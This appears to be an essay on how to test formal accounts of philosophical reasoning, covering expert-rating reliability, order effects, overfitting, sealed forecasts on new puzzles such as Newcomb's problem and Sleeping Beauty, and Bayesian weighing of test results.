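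Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If each has reliability r, the average of k experts has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.6:

| Number of experts | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Four experts who each rate the same 100 arguments can give a much better standard than one expert who rates 400, though with the smaller set, the results depend more on which arguments happen to be included.

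All of this assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 40% of the variance in their ratings comes from the quality of the argument, 20% from a bias they all share, and 40% from individual noise. Two experts' ratings still correlate at 0.6, so the tester sees nothing unusual. But an account that tracks only quality correlates with one expert's ratings at 0.63, while an account that also reproduces the bias reaches 0.77. Recruiting more experts widens the gap. With the average of a very large panel, the accurate account correlates at about 0.82 and the biased one at about 1.

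The tester can't tell from the correlations which situation they are in. To find out, someone has to look for shared biases directly, and psychologists have found a few.

### Order effects in philosophers

In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. People who see the pushing case first usually judge pushing to be wrong, and then tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly than people who saw the lever case first. But the order of the cases doesn't affect whether pulling the lever is wrong.

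Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers are immune to order effects. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups on several kinds of moral dilemma and found effects of similar size in all three. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for anyone using philosophers' judgements to test an account of reflective equilibrium, because the order of the questions can change both the judgements and the principles that are supposed to be adjusted to fit them.

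In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that making philosophers stop to think didn't reduce order effects in their judgements. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were also no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion, or reported expertise on the issue in question.

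The same study also found that wording influenced philosophers no less than other academics. It used cases like one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. But if the description says that 400 people will die for certain, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

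These studies are a problem for the expertise defence. Early experiments on irrelevant influences mostly used people with no training in philosophy. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, defenders of traditional methods replied that it was a mistake to draw conclusions about trained philosophers from such people. Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. Their experiments supported the claim that philosophers' intuitions are different, but gave no sign that they are better.

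Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this advantage was not enough to support the expertise defence as philosophers usually present it.

The order studies also face reasonable objections. Regina Rini argued that philosophers already know the trolley cases, so they may be remembering a view and trying to be consistent with it, while everyone else is reacting to something new. That would make the comparison between the groups uninformative. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued that people often have good reason to let an earlier case influence a later one. If someone notices from the pushing case that they care about using a person as a means, they have learned something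 that might bear on the lever case.

Horne and Livengood's objection would be more convincing if people who saw the cases in the opposite order eventually learned the same thing and gave the same answers, since they too have seen both cases by the end. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should also have very little left to learn from the order in which two cases are presented.

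A tester can handle these effects without deciding how bad they are for philosophy. It's enough to show different experts the cases in different orders and wordings, then drop or down-weight any item whose average rating depends on the order or wording. If every expert sees the same version, the effect biases all their ratings in the same way, and a larger panel can't remove it. The tester can also vary the order and wording of the cases when applying the account, and its verdicts should change no more than the philosophers' do.

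### When reflection settles on a fallacy

A judgement can be stable and still be wrong, as Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued against Nelson Goodman in 1980. On Goodman's view, a rule of inference is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium with the particular inferences that people accept. Stich and Nisbett replied that some people would accept the gambler's fallacy on reflection, and that this doesn't make it a good rule.

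Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row. A gambler thinks that tails must now be very likely, because six heads in a row have a probability of only 1/64. But the gambler has already seen five of them, which had a probability of 1/32, so the chance of a sixth is (1/64) / (1/32) = 1/2. Someone who doesn't see this can hold a general principle about outcomes that are "due", apply it to every game, and find that all their judgements fit together.

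Stich and Nisbett gave an example of someone who accepted the gambler's fallacy even after reflection. In a nineteenth-century logic textbook, Henry Coppée wrote that if one face of a die hasn't appeared in many throws, its chances get "stronger and stronger, until they approach very near to certainty".

Their solution was to defer to experts. Roughly, a rule is justified for a person if it fits the reflective practice of the people that person regards as authorities. A tester who compares an account with philosophers' judgements relies on a similar idea. But Coppée wrote a logic textbook, so his readers presumably regarded him as an authority. Deferring to experts helps only if they are better than everyone else, and somebody has to find that out some other way.

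The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments can't show that people's basic ability to reason is faulty. He compared reasoning to grammar. English speakers often make mistakes when they talk, but linguists still work out English grammar from speakers' intuitions, because they have nothing else to use. Cohen thought our standards for good reasoning likewise ultimately come from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences. When people appear to reason badly in an experiment, he thought, either they have misapplied a sound ability or the psychologists have misunderstood how they interpreted the question.

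On Cohen's view, the gambler hasn't finished reflecting. He would probably agree that earlier tosses don't affect the next one, which conflicts with his belief that tails is due. If someone pointed out the conflict, he could correct himself using intuitions he already has.

That seems right about many gamblers. But one can always give Cohen's reply that people haven't reflected enough, however long they have reflected and however firmly they hold on to a mistake. This does little harm with coins, because anyone can check the answer by doing the calculation or tossing a coin a few thousand times. There is no similar check for free will, so a tester can't tell whether a panel of philosophers has reflected enough or is confidently mistaken, as Coppée was in his textbook.

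A partial remedy is to include some questions with known answers that tempt people into similar mistakes, such as invalid arguments with attractive conclusions or unfamiliar puzzles about probability. If the experts usually correct themselves on these after discussion, their judgements on the other questions deserve more trust. If discussion makes them more confident in wrong answers, the tester finds this out before relying on their judgements to assess the account.

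### Passing for a philosopher

An account can also seem to agree with an expert because nobody can tell their answers apart. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether people could tell a model's answers from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on Dennett's books and articles, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, such as whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. For each question, they collected four of the model's answers, without choosing them for quality, and asked people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

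| Participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett's work | 51% |
| 302 readers of philosophy blogs | 48% |
| 98 other participants | Close to chance |
| Guessing | 20% |

The researchers expected the experts to get about 80% right. The experts got about 51%, the score they would get if they recognized Dennett's answer about 39% of the time and guessed otherwise (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

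Participants were judging which answer sounded most like Dennett, so we can't conclude from their choices that the model agreed with him about half the time. An answer can have his vocabulary, jokes and general outlook but get his view of the particular question wrong, and the experts would notice this only if they knew that view well. Dennett himself thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good, but a few were nonsense.

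An account can also fail the test even when it matches a philosopher's views. If someone encoded Dennett's commitments in the RE model and it returned exactly the principles he would accept, an expert would still identify the program's answer immediately, because it would be a list of numbered sentences. The test therefore favours language models, which are good at imitating style, over the accounts that set out their reasoning most explicitly.

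Imitation is also easiest on topics the philosopher has written a lot about, and testers learn least from those topics. Dennett published on free will and consciousness for decades, so a model trained on his work could answer many questions by rearranging what he had written. In a more useful experiment, testers would ask about a topic he had never discussed, have a third person rewrite every answer in plain prose to remove differences in style, and ask Dennett how far he accepted each answer and its reasons. His ratings would measure agreement directly, without anyone having to guess who wrote what.

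## Predicting the outcome of new puzzles

A tester can also have philosophers write new puzzles, use the account to predict how the debate over each one will go, and keep the predictions secret until the debate has happened. This takes much longer than replaying an old debate, but a success is harder to explain away.

### Prediction and accommodation

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. On his definition, it doesn't matter whether the data or the hypothesis came first. For example, astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but people often say that the theory predicted it, because Einstein apparently didn't use the orbit to construct the theory.

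A formal account's result on an old puzzle could count as a prediction if the puzzle played no part in the account's design. But it's very hard to check whether a puzzle the designer already knew influenced them, and a new puzzle avoids this problem.

It's less obvious why prediction should matter, since thinking of a theory before seeing the data doesn't make it any truer. Most philosophers who prefer predictions accept this, and say only that a successful prediction is a sign that the theory has some other virtue. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that it is a sign that the theory doesn't overfit the data.

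Suppose a gardener measures a seedling that grows exactly 1 cm a week, but in week 2 she misreads the ruler and writes down 4 cm instead of 2. After week 4 she fits two curves to her five measurements. One is the best-fitting straight line, height = week + 0.4. The other is the fourth-degree polynomial that passes through all five points.

| Week | True height (cm) | Her record | Straight line | Polynomial |
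|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | none yet | 5.4 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | none yet | 6.4 | 96 |

The polynomial fits her records perfectly but is useless for anything else. If she adds a correct measurement for week 5 and fits a new polynomial through all six points, it predicts that the seedling will be minus 24 cm tall in week 6. Because the polynomial passes through every point, it also doesn't show which measurement might be wrong. The line misses every record, but it misses week 2 by four times as much as any other, which might make her question that measurement.

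Hitchcock and Sober compare two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data when she builds hers. If this is all we know, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but we have no such evidence from Annie's good fit. If we can see that Annie took proper care to avoid overfitting, though, her theory may be just as trustworthy. They suggest that Annie's method, called accommodation, is bad only without such precautions.

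Statisticians have precise precautions. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, explain one that Hirotugu Akaike worked out in 1973. It estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data by

log L − k,

where L is the probability that the best curve in the family gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

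Nobody knows how to calculate k, the number of parameters, for an account of philosophical reasoning. In the RE model, someone chose the weights, the penalty of 0.3, the shape of G and the encoding of every sentence, and it's unclear how many parameters those choices amount to. Sealed forecasts let a tester check for overfitting without counting parameters.

Dellsén points out that accommodation has an advantage too. Someone who builds a theory to fit existing data can't have faked the data to suit the theory, because the theory didn't exist when the data were collected, whereas someone who announces a prediction has a motive to find what they predicted. The people who designed the account therefore shouldn't collect philosophers' verdicts on the new puzzles.

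### Faulty intuitions as faulty data

Timothy Williamson argues in his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) that philosophers often overfit their data, like the gardener with her polynomial. Their data are mostly verdicts on thought experiments, and some of those verdicts are wrong. In a draft chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), he calls the usual method "error-fragile" because philosophers treat one widely shared verdict as enough to refute a theory, which means one widely shared mistake can make them reject a true theory permanently.

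He traces many such mistakes to heuristics, quick mental rules that usually work. Two of the examples in Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* are these:

- We tend to ignore small differences. This saves a lot of effort, but it also makes us agree that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, and so, grain by grain, that a single grain is a heap.
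- We judge "if A, then C" by supposing that A is true and asking how plausible C then is. Williamson thinks this is why the probability of a conditional seems to be the probability of C given A, the thesis that Lewis refuted.

Everyone uses these heuristics, so checking a verdict with colleagues doesn't help much. Thinking harder may not help either, if we rely on the same heuristics when we do it.

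Williamson's clearest case of overfitting is the search for a definition of knowledge. After Gettier, philosophers added a condition to deal with each counterexample. The new definitions fitted the old cases but kept failing on new ones, and they grew until ordinary speakers could hardly follow them. Williamson compares this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles.

He doesn't defend the original definition by calling Gettier's verdict a mistake. He says a convincing defense of that kind would have to identify the heuristic responsible, show independently that people use it, show that it produces the verdict about Smith, and explain why "know" refers to justified true belief anyway. A tester could demand much the same from a designer who dismisses an awkward result by saying philosophers are wrong about the case.

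The opposite danger is an account flexible enough to fit anyone. Daniel Greco, who reviewed Williamson's book, gives a good example in *Biting Bullets*. In the standard model of belief, someone who learns that a die landed on a prime number is left with three possibilities, 2, 3 and 5, each with probability 1/3. The model can't represent a person who is unsure whether 4 is prime. We can add possibilities in which 4 is prime, but then learning that the number was prime no longer implies anything about which number it was, and the modeler has to specify each change of belief by hand. An account of philosophical reasoning that could represent any philosopher's response to any argument would likewise fail to predict how a philosopher will respond to a new one.

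### Objections to Williamson

Williamson admits that the statistical comparison is loose. Even in science, counting parameters is only a rough guide. A wave with three adjustable parameters can fit the same data as a cubic curve with four, but no sensible scientist would choose the wave just because it has fewer parameters. *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a call for papers in the philosophy journal Argumenta, still lists how to make sense of the statistical notion of overfitting in philosophy as an open question.

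One of Williamson's targets is Kit Fine's theory of meaning, which specifies what makes a sentence true separately from what makes it false. Williamson sees this as an extra degree of freedom. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, Fine (2026) replies that one can work out what makes simple sentences false from which states exclude which. For example, a patch's being red excludes its being green. He regards this relation as fixed, like the speed of light, so nobody can adjust it to fit the data. Williamson answers that something can be fixed in reality but unknown, so theorists can still vary their guesses about it. The same argument could arise over almost any setting in a formal account, which is a good reason to publish the settings before the test.

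Commenters on *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025), a post on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog Leiter Reports, raised other problems. One accepted that people make slips when they use language, but objected that Williamson treats robust patterns of use as mistakes. If competent speakers consistently use a word in some way, a theory of its meaning should presumably explain that. Another suggested that someone who finds a simple theory implausible but knows no better one could suspend judgement.

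The logician Greg Restall has a more general complaint about Williamson's method. Williamson has reached surprising conclusions, including that we know all necessary truths and that everything that exists exists necessarily. In *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, Restall (2025) argues that these conclusions come partly from Williamson's idiosyncratic understanding of logic and meaning, and that a more orthodox understanding undercuts the arguments for them. Restall's abstract doesn't discuss overfitting, but his complaint bears on it. If he is right, a preference for simple theories isn't enough on its own, because people with different views of logic will disagree about which theory is simple.

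Suppose one version of an account is simple and dismisses some common verdicts as mistakes, while another is complicated and fits them all. A tester can compare their predictions about the same new puzzles without first deciding which version is right. Williamson's argument suggests that the complicated one should do worse. However, the predictions have to be about something other than people's first verdicts, because if those verdicts come from a faulty heuristic, predicting them accurately means reproducing its errors.

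Williamson points out in a note that an AI system trained on a huge set of human answers to thought experiments might answer new ones as people do. But it would give philosophers no intelligible theory of the subject, and it wouldn't show which of the human answers were true. It therefore helps to derive two separate predictions from an account for each puzzle, one of the correct answer and one of what people will say. An account meant to improve on philosophers can then predict that they will get something wrong.

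### What to forecast

A debate about a new puzzle has several outcomes, and an account could be good at forecasting one and bad at the others.

| Forecast | How to mark it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People's first verdicts on a thought experiment | Compare the forecast percentages with the answers | Copy the verdicts on the most similar known case |
| The objections that philosophers will raise | Have judges match forecast objections with actual ones | Use the account's objections to a different puzzle |
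| Where experts will stand after discussion | Compare the forecast percentages with their final answers | Assume that nobody changes their mind |
| Which puzzles will divide experts | For each puzzle, give the probability that no answer gets 60% support | Give every puzzle the same probability |

Predicting first verdicts is the closest to ordinary psychology, and success at it provides the least evidence about reasoning. Predicting objections is much more interesting, because someone has to come up with them, which the RE model can't do.

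Objections are also the easiest forecasts to fake, because "One of the premises is false" will match something in any debate, and so will a list of 200 objections. A tester can limit the account to five objections per puzzle and use the baseline in the table to detect vague ones. For the baseline, the judges unknowingly receive the five objections meant for another puzzle. If they find as many matches with those as with the right five, the forecasts were too general to count.

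The experts' final position depends on which objections they raise and which ones persuade people. It also depends on which experts take part, as the experiments with expert raters showed, so it's better to use several separate groups.

### Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty

Some puzzles never produce a winner, so it would be a mistake to ask only which side will win. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the best-known example around 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You can take one or both of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both.

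Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever people choose. People who take one box then get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. That looks like an excellent reason to take one box. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so whatever is in them, you will get $1,000 more by taking both.

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Half a century later, in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 39% of those who answered favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

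In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Elga argued in 2000 that the answer is one third. In 1,000 repetitions there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of awakenings would follow heads. Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is one half, because Sleeping Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and always expected to wake up, so she has learned nothing relevant. In the 2020 survey, about 28% favoured one third and 19% one half, and many of the rest had no settled view.

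If an account had predicted in 1969 that philosophers would eventually agree to take one box in Newcomb's problem, we still could not tell whether it was right. A prediction about the pattern of views would have been much more useful, because it could have turned out false. For example, the account might have predicted that neither answer would get 60% support, that the division would be between people who treat their choice as evidence about the contents of the box and people who care only about what the choice can cause, and that each side would accept the other's arithmetic.

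### Right answers and attitudes

Even when philosophers disagree about a puzzle, some questions about it have uncontroversial answers. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates capability questions, which have a uniquely correct answer, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. For Newcomb's problem, "What does causal decision theory recommend?" could be a capability question, and "What should you actually do?" could be an attitude question. Causal decision theory recommends choosing by what your action can cause, so you should take both boxes according to that theory.

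The researchers gave both kinds of question to a range of language models. The models' attitudes varied a lot but were consistent across question types. Models that did better on the capability questions were more favourable to evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the action that would be the best news, and so take one box.

Developers train their better models on different text and in different ways, and either difference could explain the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that understanding the subject leads people, or even just models, to take one box, and it doesn't establish which answers to the attitude questions are correct.

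The division is still very useful to a tester, who can mark the account right or wrong on the capability questions and compare its forecast with the pattern of expert opinion on the attitude questions. The capability questions also help the tester interpret the panel's answers. If a third of the experts can't say what causal decision theory recommends, the panel's disagreement about Newcomb's problem may be partly a misunderstanding, and it would be better to look at the other experts' answers separately.

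### A sealed test, step by step

1. **Commission the puzzles.** Ask a dozen philosophers who haven't seen the account to write two each, on assigned topics, and not to publish or discuss them. Assigned topics stop everyone from writing another trolley problem. Some of the puzzles should be easy, or the account can do well by always forecasting disagreement.
2. **Freeze everything.** Fix the account's settings, the encoding rules and the baselines before anyone involved in the design sees a puzzle.
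3. **Make the forecasts as numbers.** "Opinion will be mixed" can hardly fail. "50% will say yes, 30% no, and 20% will be undecided" can.
4. **Seal them.** Give the file to someone outside the project, or publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
5. **Hold the debate.** Experts answer alone, write down objections, discuss the puzzle in separate groups, and answer again. Neither they nor the organizers should know the forecasts, because a forecast could influence the result.
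6. **Open the file and score all of it.** Report every puzzle, including the embarrassing ones.

Sealing the file matters because people misremember what they expected, and sometimes lie about it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result she already had. They quote a source that compares this to "fabricating experimental results", and note that the pretence makes sense only if predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known one does.

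New puzzles also avoid most of the problem of leaked answers. However, a philosopher trying to write a new puzzle may produce Newcomb's problem with different details. If the account's prediction relies only on that resemblance, the baseline that copies the answer from the most similar known case should do equally well.

### An example with numbers

Here is an invented puzzle. Rosa promises her dying brother that she will visit their mother's grave every year. A month later she finds the promise a burden and takes a harmless pill that makes her forget it. She never visits the grave. Did she do wrong, and if so, was it by breaking her promise?

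Suppose 40 experts discuss this. At the end, 20 say that she broke her promise, 16 that she did something wrong other than breaking it, and 4 that she did nothing wrong. A simple score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast shares and the actual ones, so lower is better. The account forecast 55%, 30% and 15%, and its score is

(0.55 − 0.50)² + (0.30 − 0.40)² + (0.15 − 0.10)² = 0.015.

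| Forecast | Broke promise | Other wrong | No wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.015 |
| Experts' first answers, unchanged | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.020 |
| Equal shares | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 0.087 |
| Most similar known case | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.180 |
| Actual result | 50% | 40% | 10% | |

The account easily beat two of the baselines. It only just beat the assumption that nobody would change their mind, although that baseline used the panel's first answers, which the account wasn't given.

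The gap between 0.015 and 0.020 is too small to mean anything on one puzzle. Forty experts are a sample, and a different forty would have given somewhat different answers. If the true shares among all experts were exactly 50%, 40% and 10%, and a forecaster knew this, their average score on panels of 40 would still be

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 40 = 0.0145.

So the account's score is about as good as anyone could expect, and most of the remaining error could be luck. The tester needs more puzzles to find out whether the account is better than the baseline. If the results on different puzzles are independent, an account that was no better than the baseline would beat it on at least 15 out of 20 puzzles only about 2% of the time.

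A low score also doesn't mean that Rosa broke her promise, since the experts could be wrong.

### Building an agent and waiting for it to be puzzled

Some accounts try to explain why people find a question puzzling. These accounts allow a different kind of prediction, which is that an agent built to work as the account describes should become puzzled in the same way.

The best-developed example is about consciousness. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers asks why people think and say that consciousness is so hard to explain. This looks easier to answer than explaining consciousness itself, because it's a question about what people do. Someone who thinks consciousness is an illusion and someone who thinks it is fundamental can agree that people say it is puzzling, and both need to explain why people say so.

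Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris made a start in 2017 with *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*. Illusionists think we seem to have experiences with special, inexplicable qualities because of how our brains represent their own workings. Muehlhauser and Shlegeris wrote a small program that uses a theorem prover to reason about colours and about its own experiences of them. The program uses the premises they gave it to reach conclusions that resemble some of the things people find puzzling about experience.

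The program shows that this part of the theory is definite enough to run, which most theories of consciousness are not. But it is a weak test, because the programmers chose premises that would lead to the conclusions they wanted, so the result is another case of accommodation. The test would be much stronger if the agent produced a confusion that nobody had planned and psychologists then found the same confusion in people.

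Williamson's heuristics would be easy to test this way. Suppose a program labels 10,000 grains of sand a heap and keeps the label whenever one grain is removed. It will eventually label a single grain a heap. If it also has a rule that one grain is never a heap, it will contradict itself, as people do. The rules guarantee this contradiction, so the interesting result would be how the program's general methods for handling contradictions deal with it. The program might reject the rule about single grains, or it might accept each step but not the conclusion, as most of us do.

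The tester should also remove the part that supposedly causes the puzzlement and run the agent again. If it's still puzzled, the explanation was wrong, at least for that agent. A language model is a poor choice for this test, since it may just repeat what people have written about consciousness. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that human puzzlement has the same cause, or that the puzzlement is unjustified.

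### Dividing a subject into parts

Other predictions concern what happens to a subject after philosophers have worked on it. Carnap wanted a new concept to be fruitful, and Ruthenis suggests what this means in philosophy. On this account, philosophical reasoning is the search for a set of concepts that divides some part of the world into pieces that people can study separately. Ruthenis thinks physicists can work without training in psychology because earlier philosophical work drew the boundary between the two subjects well.

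He asks for concepts that are compact, lead to fairly accurate predictions and cover nearly everything in the domain. To make this formal, he borrows an idea from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and let H be a summary of it in terms of the new concepts. H is a good summary if the details are approximately independent of one another once we know H:

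P(L₁, L₂, … | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

For example, suppose two thermometers are in a room that is hot on half of all days, and each reads "high" with probability 0.9 on hot days and 0.1 on cold ones. Each reads "high" half the time, so if they were unrelated, both would read "high" on 25% of days. In fact both do so on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of days. But on hot days, both read "high" 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9, the figure we would expect if they were unrelated. Once we know whether the room is hot, reading one thermometer doesn't help us predict the other, so "the temperature of the room" is a good concept for this domain.

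The proposal makes some predictions that could fail. Concepts found using one set of examples should also work on new ones. Ruthenis thinks phlogiston failed this test, because its supporters needed it to have positive mass in some materials and negative mass in others, and usually invented the explanation after seeing the experiment. Researchers who accept a good division of a subject should also be able to make progress on one part without waiting for the others. A tester could use an account to divide a young subject, then check ten years later whether researchers in one part still have to keep up with the rest.

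Ruthenis also takes disagreement about how to divide a subject, such as psychology, as a sign that nobody has found the right division yet. That seems too strong as a general rule, because people can reject a correct division for a long time.

The formula is also hard to apply to the questions philosophers discuss. The details are clear for a room with two thermometers, but nobody has a data set about free will from which to calculate the probabilities. The proposal also has trouble with Gettier, who showed that a definition was wrong without dividing anything into parts. An account of philosophical reasoning should cover his argument, which is one of the most admired of the last century. Ruthenis may have described how philosophy produces new sciences rather than how philosophers reason in general.

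### Feedback from reality

A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wanted a more practical test. The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against the world, so good philosophy needs feedback from reality and "should make you stronger". The commenter expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard alone. On this view, someone who had solved how to do philosophy should be able to develop new kinds of science very quickly, or found institutions that last for generations.

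Dai found this hard to make sense of. He asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify, and for examples of people who had succeeded this way. The commenter replied that the more natural question is what anyone can make progress on without constant contact with reality, and pointed out that physicists build huge particle accelerators to get small amounts of evidence. The commenter added that raising money, debating people and failing a lot had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding their own values.

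That doesn't really answer Dai, who had asked for philosophical questions. The history of computing suggests that each of them has a point. Turing's analysis of what a person can calculate by rote was very useful, which is some evidence that he had understood something. But he reached it by thinking about a person with a pencil, years before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer to learn from.

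Practical success is also a noisy test of a method. A company can thrive because its founder is charming or lucky, and many institutions with incompatible doctrines have lasted for centuries. A tester would need a comparison. For example, they could take a large group of research teams and randomly assign half to use the account to decide which concepts to work with, and the other half to use their own judgement.

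Some philosophical disagreements wouldn't show up even then. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If her confidence in heads is one third, she expects to lose about 7 cents on each ticket, so she refuses. If her confidence is one half, she values a single ticket at 50 cents, but she knows she would buy two if the coin landed tails. She would then have equal chances of gaining 60 cents and losing 80, so she refuses too, and her choice doesn't show which level of confidence she has.

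## Weighing the results together and extending them to open questions

A bad account can pass several of these tests, so the tester should ask which other accounts would also pass each one, rather than just count passes. Passing a consistency check, for example, is very weak evidence, because an account whose conclusions never change passes too.

### An example with three explanations

Suppose an account has passed a historical replay, agreed with experts and made good forecasts about new puzzles. It may have done so because it tracks good reasoning. But it may instead copy current opinion, or be overfitted to cases its designers already knew. The tester can write down how likely each explanation seemed at the start, and how likely an account of that kind would be to pass each test. These numbers are only illustrative:

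| Explanation | Probability before testing | Chance of passing the replay | Chance of agreeing with experts | Chance of passing on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks good reasoning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copies current opinion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Overfitted | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Bayes' theorem tells the tester to multiply each starting probability by the chances of the results so far, and then divide by the total. After the replay and the comparison with experts, the products are

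0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112 (good reasoning),

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 (copying),

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135 (overfitting).

They add up to 0.607, so the probability that the account tracks good reasoning is 0.112 / 0.607 ≈ 0.18. Although the account has passed two tests, the tester should trust it slightly less than before. The replay hardly helped, because all three kinds of account usually pass it. The comparison with experts favoured copying, because an account that tracks good reasoning will sometimes differ from experts who are wrong, while one that copies their opinions rarely will.

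On the new puzzles, by contrast, a good reasoner is more than twice as likely as a copier to pass, and seven times as likely as an overfitted account. Passing raises the probability of good reasoning to about 0.39 and lowers the probability of overfitting to 0.07. Copying is still the most likely explanation, at 0.54. If the account had failed, the probability of good reasoning would have dropped to 0.08.

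The result depends heavily on giving a copying program only a 0.3 chance of passing. If the tester asked only for forecasts of what philosophers would say, a program that had absorbed their opinions might do as well as a good reasoner. Its chance of passing would then be 0.7, and the final probability of good reasoning would be only 0.23.

The tester can also use such a table to choose the next test. In this example the main rival explanation is copying, so a good next test would be a set of problems with provable answers that most philosophers get wrong at first. If a good reasoner passes this test with probability 0.6, a copier with probability 0.1 and an overfitted account with probability 0.2, then passing it raises the probability of good reasoning from 0.39 to 0.78.

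Multiplying the chances assumes that the results are independent once we know which explanation is right. On that assumption, success on a second set of new puzzles would raise the probability from 0.39 to 0.62. But if the same few philosophers wrote both sets, an account that succeeded by luck on one might well do so on the other, so the true increase would be smaller.

People will also disagree about the starting probabilities. Someone who began at 0.5 for good reasoning, and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportion as before, would end at 0.72 instead of 0.39. Publishing the chances of passing separately therefore helps readers redo the calculation with their own starting probabilities.

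### Finding out which part failed

A failure is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because running an account requires an encoding and some background assumptions. Pierre Duhem noticed the same problem in physics more than a century ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains it with one of his examples. Newton and his followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem replied that this showed only that at least one of the particle theorists' assumptions was wrong. It could have been the idea of particles or an assumption about how water acts on them.

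Blaming an assumption instead of the theory is sometimes right. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury didn't move as predicted either, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

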